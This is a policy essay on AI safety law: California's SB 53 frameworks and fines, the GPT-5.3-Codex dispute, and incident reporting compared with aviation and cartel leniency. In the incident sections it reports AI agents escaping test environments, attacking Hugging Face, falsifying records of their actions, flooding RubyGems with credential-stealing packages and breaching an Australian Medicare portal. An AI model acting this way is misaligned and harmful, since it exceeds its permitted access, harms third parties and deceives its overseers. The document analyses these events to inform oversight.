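Suppose a company is choosing between two sentences. One promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release. The other states that the company may arrange outside tests as appropriate. The specific promise brings goodwill worth $1 million. There is a one in five chance that the test will delay a release and cost $10 million in sales, and otherwise it costs almost nothing. If the company skips a promised test, the state has a 50 percent chance of catching it and winning in court. (All the figures are invented, and they leave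 out the embarrassment of being caught.)

With a fine of $1 million, skipping the test costs the company $500,000 on average, so it would skip the test to avoid a $10 million delay. Making the promise then costs only a fifth of $500,000, or $100,000, which is less than the goodwill is worth. The company therefore makes the promise and breaks it when keeping it becomes expensive.

With a fine of $30 million, skipping the test costs $15 million on average, so the company would keep its promise. But making the promise now costs a fifth of $10 million, or $2 million. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company writes the vague sentence instead.

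| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the wording | Promises the test, but skips it when it is expensive | Promises nothing specific |
| The law requires the specific promise | Skips the test when it is expensive | Always does the test |

Raising the fine could have opposite effects, depending on whether the law sets minimum content. If the company chooses the wording, it will respond to a higher fine by dropping a promise that it would have kept four times out of five. When the law requires that specific promise, the higher fine makes the company keep it every time.

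California sets a small fine and almost no minimum requirements for what a framework must contain. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If the example holds, such companies will keep making fairly strong promises and break some under pressure, although bad publicity probably deters well-known companies more than the fine does.

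The rules on revision also matter, because a company that can drop a promise just before it becomes hard to keep has little to fear from any fine. SB 53 requires the company to explain the change, which can bring some bad publicity, but it doesn't impose a waiting period. A law could instead require a model to meet the framework in force when its training began.

### Company frameworks before and after January 2026

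Many frameworks were already vague before California could fine companies for breaking them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

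Most of the frameworks described important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". None defined, in terms an outsider could verify, the level of risk the company would accept. The scores measure what the documents contain, not what the companies do, so a company with a poor document could have good internal practices.

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them:

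- In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version it "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing had gone.
- Google DeepMind had set one of its danger thresholds at AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors' models already pose.

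Neither company clearly explained the changes. Both made them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they were not responding to fines that the state could already impose. They may have been preparing for the law, since the legislature had been considering the bill since January, but there is no evidence of this. The law's clearest improvement is probably that a large developer making such changes now would have to publish a justification if they counted as material.

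Anthropic made the most discussed change after the law took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety requirements. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic (2026) calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

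Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

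None of these reasons is fear of a fine under SB 53. Anthropic lists the California law among its policy's successes, as an example of governments adopting the idea. California enforces a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before the law took effect to meet its legal duties. Anthropic announced at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

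Keeping two documents is a sensible response to the two incentives, because the company can be ambitious in the voluntary one and careful in the enforceable one. But readers may assume that the better-known document is the binding one. The ban on misleading statements about risk management should still apply to both, so a company could not lawfully claim in its voluntary policy to have safeguards it knew it lacked.

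Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The commitments were never very binding, since Anthropic could rewrite the policy several times in five months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

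The research institute GovAI was cautiously favourable. Its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

So some frameworks became weaker before the law applied, and a voluntary one became weaker afterwards for reasons unrelated to the law. We can't tell from this record whether SB 53 has made promises stronger or weaker. Comparing successive versions of the compliance frameworks would be a better test, but that will take a few years.

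### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI seemed not to have put them in place before the release.

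OpenAI denied any violation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said the wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. It also said, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts, that the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

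OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as high anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, yet went ahead without the extra safeguards. Both decisions may be defensible, but a framework that doesn't specify who must prove what lets a company decide case by case how to treat uncertainty.

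Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the breach, because the good-faith exception covers only statements, though it might reduce the fine. If the court found the text ambiguous, OpenAI would have a good chance of winning, and other companies would learn that unclear drafting protects them. Courts often resolve ambiguity in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, but the law has no such rule for safety frameworks. Adding one would remove much of the benefit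 of writing vaguely.

A similar dispute began in July, after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development. Johnston agreed. The dispute was again about whether a model met a description that OpenAI had written and would apply itself.

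In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises similar conduct by fining companies that break their frameworks or make misleading statements, but the complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a part, because violations of other statutes can support a claim under the unfair competition law. The older laws also let a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

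### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and companies in return disclose evidence that public bodies can check. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations that the law affects, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' filings.

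For the bargain to work, a framework has to contain claims that could turn out to be false. Google DeepMind's old threshold gave the example of a doubling in the rate of progress, which outsiders could compare with findings such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The phrase "historical rates" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which years to compare or how large an increase would matter.

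There are good arguments against putting too much detail in a framework. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that a precise threshold can measure the wrong thing, and a company that must obey an outdated framework might spend its effort on tests from which it no longer learns much. Detailed descriptions of security also help thieves. And companies that measure themselves against fixed standards may lose business to rivals that don't.

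These objections apply much more to technical thresholds than to procedures. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks, the result scored 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies already know how to write clear rules about who decides, who can object and who checks. For example, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. The median company scored 20 percent on governance, so most have not adopted rules that others have shown to be workable.

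California could therefore require specific procedural commitments now, even without knowing the right biological or cyber thresholds. A framework might have to name the person who can stop a release, list the tests required before release and explain what happens when the results are unclear. OpenAI's framework would have been much easier to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex if it had explained how to handle unclear results.

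### Public frameworks and confidential filings

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers that sign the Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California requires companies to publish their whole frameworks, with redactions allowed, but doesn't require them to give officials an unredacted copy.

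Publishing a framework lets outsiders with time and strong motives check whether the company follows it. The Midas Project found the possible breach by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company published about its model, which it could not have done under a purely confidential system. But outsiders can't see behind the redactions or make a company answer their questions. Employees can also check a public promise against what they see at work, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

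The AI Office can do both. It can also compare several companies' unredacted frameworks and ask the company with the weakest one why it lacks a safeguard that the others have. This depends on officials having the staff and the will to read closely. Gujarat's pollution regulator received every audit report and treated most of them as a formality, and if the AI Office did the same, nobody outside the office would know.

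California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The July attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was running internally, so the public can't read the most relevant assessment, if the company made one.

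Even officials may struggle to get the full text. In his complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If so, requiring companies to keep unredacted originals for five years is of limited use unless they must also hand them over. If companies had to publish a redacted framework and file the complete one with the state, officials in New York or California could judge whether the redactions were necessary, which nobody outside the company can do now.

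### Disclosure and the race between developers

Rival developers also read these documents. In the petrol markets, prices sometimes rose because stations could watch each other, and *Racing to the Precipice*, a theoretical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), suggests that something similar could happen with AI. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and concludes that the risk of disaster can rise as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

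In the model, each team has a capability set by chance and chooses how much safety to aim for. Safety slows it down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose there are two teams, both quantities run from 0 to 1, and every level of capability is equally likely. Each team hates the other so much that it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

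| What the teams know | What they choose | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | Both choose a safety level of 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Only their own capability | Each chooses half its capability | 67 percent |
| Both capabilities | The weaker team chooses 0, and the stronger one chooses a level equal to its lead | 67 percent |

In the third case, the weaker team gives up all safety in the hope of catching up. The stronger team can then be only as safe as its lead allows. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if its lead is 0.8 and 95 percent if its lead is 0.05.

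The average danger rises when the teams learn their own capabilities, and in this example it doesn't rise further when they learn each other's. Real developers already have a fair idea of how good their own models are, so the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows. For these developers, publishing capabilities would make a close race more dangerous and a one-sided race safer. In the paper, more teams and more hostility between them also tend to increase the danger.

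The model makes the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the first team to finish wins everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face attack came from models still in testing, which suggests that a developer can do damage well before it wins. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single choice with a race over many rounds and found that the time needed to win matters a great deal. When that time is short, teams that ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off. When it is long, private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and strict safety rules can do harm by slowing useful progress.

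Neither paper has been tested against the behaviour of real AI companies, but both help separate two kinds of information that a framework or risk report may contain. A rival can use information about *capabilities* to judge how close the race is, and information about *safeguards* to judge whether the other side is cutting corners on safety.

If both teams in the two-team example could bind themselves to full safety before they knew who was ahead, and each could verify that the other had done so, the more capable team would still win, but without any chance of disaster. Each team's chance of winning safely would be one in two, compared with one in six in the second and third rows. A team that already knew it was behind would have no reason to agree, which is an argument for imposing the duty by law. An enforceable public framework is a step towards such a commitment only if its terms are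 specific enough for rivals to rely on.

Publishing weak safeguards could also encourage other companies to weaken theirs. Several frameworks already let a company relax its standards if competitors have lower ones, so a company can cite a rival's weakened safeguards to justify relaxing its own. GovAI has raised this worry about Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic had originally hoped for a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If companies instead copied weaker standards, a legal minimum would limit how far they could lower their own.

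SB 53 adds little to what rivals know about released models, since companies already advertise what those models can do. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive, and California's confidential channel keeps assessments of them away from competitors. But it also hides the safeguards, which would be useful for rivals and the public to see. The state could keep the capability results confidential and publish a description of the safeguards, leaving out details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

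## Incident reporting in aviation and AI: who receives the report and what counts

SB 53 and the other state laws also require AI developers to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. A company that reports an event may give the government evidence against itself, so it has a reason to decide that the event didn't count. American regulators faced the same problem with pilots in the 1970s, and later with companies that fixed prices.

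### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *ASRS* notes that airlines had no system for sharing such warnings with one another.

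The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules for pilots, opened a reporting scheme in spring 1975. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA promised not to discipline people who promptly reported an incident or anyone else involved in it. The promise did not cover crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. After six months the scheme had received no reports, according to a former director of its successor, interviewed by the pilots' association AOPA for *Safety through confidentiality*.

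Pilots had reason to doubt the promise of immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew that scheme's offer of immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that the agency abandoned the scheme. Many pilots and controllers also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the 1975 scheme, and the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports.

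The FAA asked NASA to take over, because NASA did research on aviation but had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and handled each report in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller or other witness sent in a form with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. If it did, NASA passed it to the authorities with the name attached.
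3. An analyst could phone the reporter for more detail. The analyst then removed everything that might identify the reporter, and posted the strip back as proof of filing.
4. The anonymous version went into a database. If it revealed an urgent hazard, NASA alerted the FAA or whoever else could fix it.

The scheme gave people who reported to NASA two kinds of immunity. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and reports it, and a controller has also noticed. Under *use immunity*, the FAA can't use the pilot's report as evidence, but it can still punish the pilot using the controller's evidence. Under *transactional immunity*, it can't punish the pilot for the mistake at all.

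The new system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts in its first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). Its designers had expected 2,000 reports a year but soon had more than 5,000. Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's scheme at about tenfold, which can't be right if the FAA received no reports, but both accounts describe a very large increase.

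The FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975, so that offer was not enough. However, the move to NASA also brought anonymity and the backing of the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the new recipient. The near-collision scheme also collected reports under the FAA until the agency withdrew the immunity it had promised, so pilots were apparently willing to report to a regulator before then.

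### The 1979 dispute over immunity

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end transactional immunity but keep the reports anonymous. He said that over two years the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop another 116 because of the reporting scheme. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 percent of the lost cases failed instead because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

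The two sides compromised, and transactional immunity now protects only the person who files the report, not everyone involved. It covers only inadvertent violations by people with a clean recent record. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty.

Reports kept increasing after the FAA weakened immunity, although critics had warned that people would stop reporting. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by the time of the dispute and more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s, an average of roughly 17,000 a year in between. Air traffic also grew in that time, so the increase doesn't prove that the change was harmless. It is consistent with Reynard's view that a scheme could perhaps start without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

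The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented, and Bond argued that the FAA learned nothing important from the reports. But there have been individual successes. After two pilots separately reported that controllers had sent them towards high ground at an unsafe altitude near Las Vegas, the FAA changed its procedures there.

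The design of the scheme was therefore decisive for whether people reported, but this was not a reversal, because the FAA's version merely failed.

### Leniency for companies that confess to price-fixing

In 1978 the US Justice Department began offering immunity to companies that confessed to belonging to a *cartel*, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices. Immunity was not automatic, and prosecutors had considerable discretion over who received it, according to the department's *Fighting Cartels*. The department rewrote the policy in 1993. Under the new *Corporate Leniency Policy*, leniency "will be granted" to a company that reports before an investigation begins and meets six conditions. The new policy also protected all officers and employees who cooperated.

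About one company a year applied under the old policy, which did not expose a single international cartel. By 2004 the rate of applications had risen nearly twentyfold, according to *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004). At the time, Hammond ran the department's criminal enforcement against cartels.

A simple calculation shows why a guarantee could matter so much. Suppose a company faces a fine of $100 million and a 20 percent chance that prosecutors will catch it, so that silence costs $20 million on average. Confessing means giving up $5 million in future cartel profits. If the company thinks it has a 70 percent chance of immunity, confessing costs it $30 million in expected fines plus the $5 million, so it stays silent. If immunity is certain, confessing costs only $5 million, so it confesses. (The figures are invented.)

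But if the chance of getting caught is only 3 percent, silence has an expected cost of $3 million, and the company says nothing even with guaranteed immunity. Hammond calls severe penalties and a real fear of detection prerequisites for leniency, and says his division had the help of FBI agents, secret recordings and search warrants. The 1993 policy met with scepticism and took time to work, according to Competition Policy International's *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019). Tougher enforcement, rather than the new wording, may therefore explain some of the rise in applications.

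In theory, offering leniency to cartel members who confess can increase the number of cartels instead of reducing it. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) models an authority with limited staff that takes on every leniency case and has less time for other cases. Cartels that don't confess are then less likely to be convicted, and under some conditions the total number of cartels rises even as many apply for leniency. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of US cases and found a pattern consistent with better detection and deterrence. Harrington and Chang describe the empirical studies as a whole as mixed.

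Leniency also depends on each cartel member knowing that another could confess first and take the only full immunity on offer. An AI developer that has an incident usually has no partner in the offence who could report it first, but its employees may know about it. Hammond says a separate leniency policy for individuals is valuable mainly because it leads companies to report first, for fear that an employee will. Legal protection for AI whistleblowers could put similar pressure on developers, even if few employees ever use it.

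### What AI developers must report

California's definition of a *critical safety incident* has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
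- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same term, and each defines it in its own law. New York's law also exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

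The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
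| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Who can penalise the developer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
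| Protection for reporting | For staff who manage serious risks | No whistleblower protection in this law | For staff, with an anonymous channel inside large developers | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

In Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another public safety body within 24 hours, as Levi and colleagues explain.

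In Illinois and the EU, developers report to a body that can penalise them, as pilots did in 1975. California partly separates reporting from enforcement. The emergency office that receives the reports can't sue, but the attorney general can sue and can see the reports. None of these laws guarantees that the government won't use a report against the company that files it.

Distrust of the recipient can reduce reporting even though AI developers are legally obliged to report, whereas pilots reported voluntarily. The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the definition, and often only the developer knows that it happened. A company that fears the recipient can therefore read the definition narrowly.

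LawAI criticises how little an incident report to California has to contain. The developer gives the date, explains why the event meets the definition, states whether the company was using the model internally and briefly describes what happened. Officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the public gets only yearly totals. Members of the public can also report incidents to the emergency office, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, although they will seldom know about incidents inside a company.

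### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on 9 July during the incident, was also involved. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) applies the European rules to these events in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and has separately analysed California's rules.

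In California, the first three categories don't seem to fit, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might fit, since the models got past controls meant to contain them and some falsified records of what they had done. But OpenAI would have had to conclude that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which LawAI says a developer can't judge with confidence. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it isn't publicly known whether the internal model passed that threshold. California therefore probably did not require a report, or OpenAI at least had a respectable argument for not filing one.

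New York and Illinois could not have required a report either, because their laws were not yet in force. Whether they would require one for a similar attack in 2027 would depend on how far their definitions share California's focus on physical harm.

Under the EU Act's wording, only "serious harm to property" could plausibly apply, and lawyers generally take property here to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. Neither is binding, and both could be read as covering only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that they also cover attacks by a model, because in the Commission's example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment, the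 model is the actor.

The Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and the internal model was not for sale. LawAI argues that the incident still fell under the Act because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a useful report would also have to cover the internal model. If OpenAI had used only unreleased models, it would have had a stronger case for reporting nothing.

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office and disclosed it publicly. The report gave the regulator, which has power over the company, information that no American law clearly required OpenAI to provide. The precedent would also make it awkward for OpenAI, and perhaps for other signatories, to argue later that attacks by a model don't count as reportable incidents.

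The July case is weaker evidence that the European duty works, because OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company may have read the rules differently in the two cases, or reported the July attack mainly out of goodwill. Governor Newsom has since ordered state officials to propose a new definition for California that would cover a loss of control like this one.

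### The Medicare breach and the missing recipient

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a non-public portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

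California's definition would probably have missed this breach too, since it caused no reported injury. In the EU, the breach might count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it involved a model on the European market, but OpenAI has not said whether it reported the incident there. LawAI wants the EU reporting duty to cover internal models whenever an incident has a substantial impact within the EU, but even that might not cover an attack on a computer system in Australia.

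Even with a better definition, Australia might not have learned of the breach sooner. Even if OpenAI had reported it to California within 15 days, SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies with which officials may share a report. Under the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, a report would have reached officials in those states sooner, but not the government whose portal the agent had entered.

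Who receives the report can matter more to the victim of an attack than the deadline for filing it. Lawmakers could require a developer to notify both a regulator and the owner of any system that the developer's models enter without permission. This rule would have covered Hugging Face and Medicare without anyone having to judge whether the incident was serious.

California's officials also can't share reports with other developers that might have the same weakness. Much the same gap let United's warning stay inside the airline in 1974. Google has revealed that its Gemini model broke into three companies during testing in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. An early warning might have led other developers to check their own test environments. But it might have changed nothing at OpenAI, whose own agents had caused trouble at RubyGems in the same month.

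### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition of a reportable incident excludes most near-misses, the events from which aviation has learned most. Accidents are rare, and the people who could explain them may be dead or worried about lawsuits. Aviation's reporting system accepts reports on anything that seems unsafe and passes accidents to other investigators. Reynard writes that its staff could not say which reports were trivial, because a report that looked unimportant might reveal a real problem when combined with others. California's definition is nearly the opposite, with three of its four categories applying only after someone has been harmed.

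A broad definition of an incident could produce more reports than the recipient can handle. According to an Axios report cited by Institute for Law & AI writers, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models did something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. If developers filed all of these, an emergency office with a few AI specialists could not study them properly.

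Suppose that 10,000 unusual events happen in a year, that 20 of them reveal a serious flaw, and that officials have time to examine 1,000 reports. (These numbers are invented.)

| What developers must report | Reports | Serious flaws among them | Serious flaws officials find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only events that cause harm | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A list of specific events, harmful or not | 300 | 12 | 12 |
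| Everything unusual, which officials read in random order | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Everything unusual, after sorting that puts most serious cases first | 10,000 | 20 | 16 |

Officials find the most flaws under the broadest reporting rule if they can sort the reports well. If they can't, it does no better than the narrowest rule and could do worse, because reading the reports takes time away from inspections and investigations, as in Harrington and Chang's model of cartel enforcement. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors count sorting reports among California's important early choices, along with the level of detail in frameworks.

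Aviation shows that a small staff can handle many reports. In 2017 the aviation reporting system took in 94,302 reports with a staff of 28, some part-time, and a budget that had not grown since 1997. At least two analysts read each report and flagged those that needed immediate action, and about 7 percent of reports entered the public database. These analysts mostly judged familiar kinds of mistakes and had decades of earlier reports for comparison, but officials who receive AI reports will have neither advantage at first.

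LawAI recommends something close to the second row of the table. It would have California require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or critical infrastructure is damaged, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer can observe these events without estimating catastrophic risk. LawAI would also require reports of near-misses that the developer itself considers important to public safety, and let officials add categories without new legislation. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, so that smaller but dangerous ones are included.

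The phrase "gets around its developer's controls" could still cover many harmless events in testing, so the state would need to define it carefully. A wider reporting duty also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California have the same weakness, because a developer that does fewer assessments has less to summarise.

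AI incident reporting could follow aviation in separating the two purposes of reporting. Developers could have a legal duty to report a short list of serious events to a regulator, and a voluntary channel for everything else, run by a body that can't penalise them. Reynard warns that mandatory schemes may bring in more reports but that these tend to be superficial, whereas people who report voluntarily explain what went wrong.

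Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but readers of a detailed incident report could often tell which of a handful of developers it came from. The promise not to use a report as evidence would therefore have to be legally binding. LawAI suggests that the EU could protect companies from penalties for incidents they report, or at least treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

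A company could abuse such protection, as Bond complained that pilots did, by running reckless tests and then filing a report to escape the consequences. The 1979 compromise offers a workable limit, since it excludes deliberate violations and repeat offenders and leaves the violation on the record. A version for AI could also leave victims free to sue. As with cartels, companies will have little reason to use the protection unless they think the government might find out anyway. LawAI proposes letting California's emergency office demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and make developers keep evidence for five years.

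## Rules on AI developers or on those who adapt their models: when a weak standard lowers safety

The duty to report incidents falls on the company that trains a model. But many people use AI through a product that another company built on that model, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. The *upstream developer* builds the general-purpose model, and the *downstream developer* adapts it for a particular use. A safety rule can apply to either company or to both.

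*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a weak safety standard for the downstream developer could make a product less safe than having no rule. Regulating the downstream developer may seem sensible because it knows most about how its customers will use the product. But an upstream developer that knows the law will force the downstream developer to meet the standard can leave more of the safety work to that company.

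The paper analyses a mathematical model and contains no data on real companies. Within the model, the result is a true reversal because a low standard reduces safety and a higher one increases it.

### How the model works

The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one developer, both or neither.
2. The two developers agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream developer brings the technology to a safety level *a*.
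4. The downstream developer raises it to a final level *b*, or leaves it where it is.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either withdraws beforehand, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety:

upstream payoff = s × r × b − c₁ × a²

downstream payoff = (1 − s) × r × b − c₂ × (b − a)²

Here *s* is the upstream developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₁ and c₂ set the cost of safety work for each company. Costs rise with the square of the amount of safety, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

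The downstream developer moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. Another unit of safety earns it (1 − s)r and costs 2c₂(b − a). It stops when the two are equal:

b = a + (1 − s)r ÷ 2c₂

If this is below the legal minimum, it goes up to the minimum instead, or withdraws if that would mean a loss.

The upstream developer predicts this response. Without a rule, each unit it adds raises final safety by one unit, which earns it sr and costs 2c₁a. Its best choice is therefore:

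a = sr ÷ 2c₁

A downstream minimum *m* gives it a second option, which is to do only as much as its customer needs to reach *m* without a loss:

a = m − √((1 − s)rm ÷ c₂), or zero if this is negative

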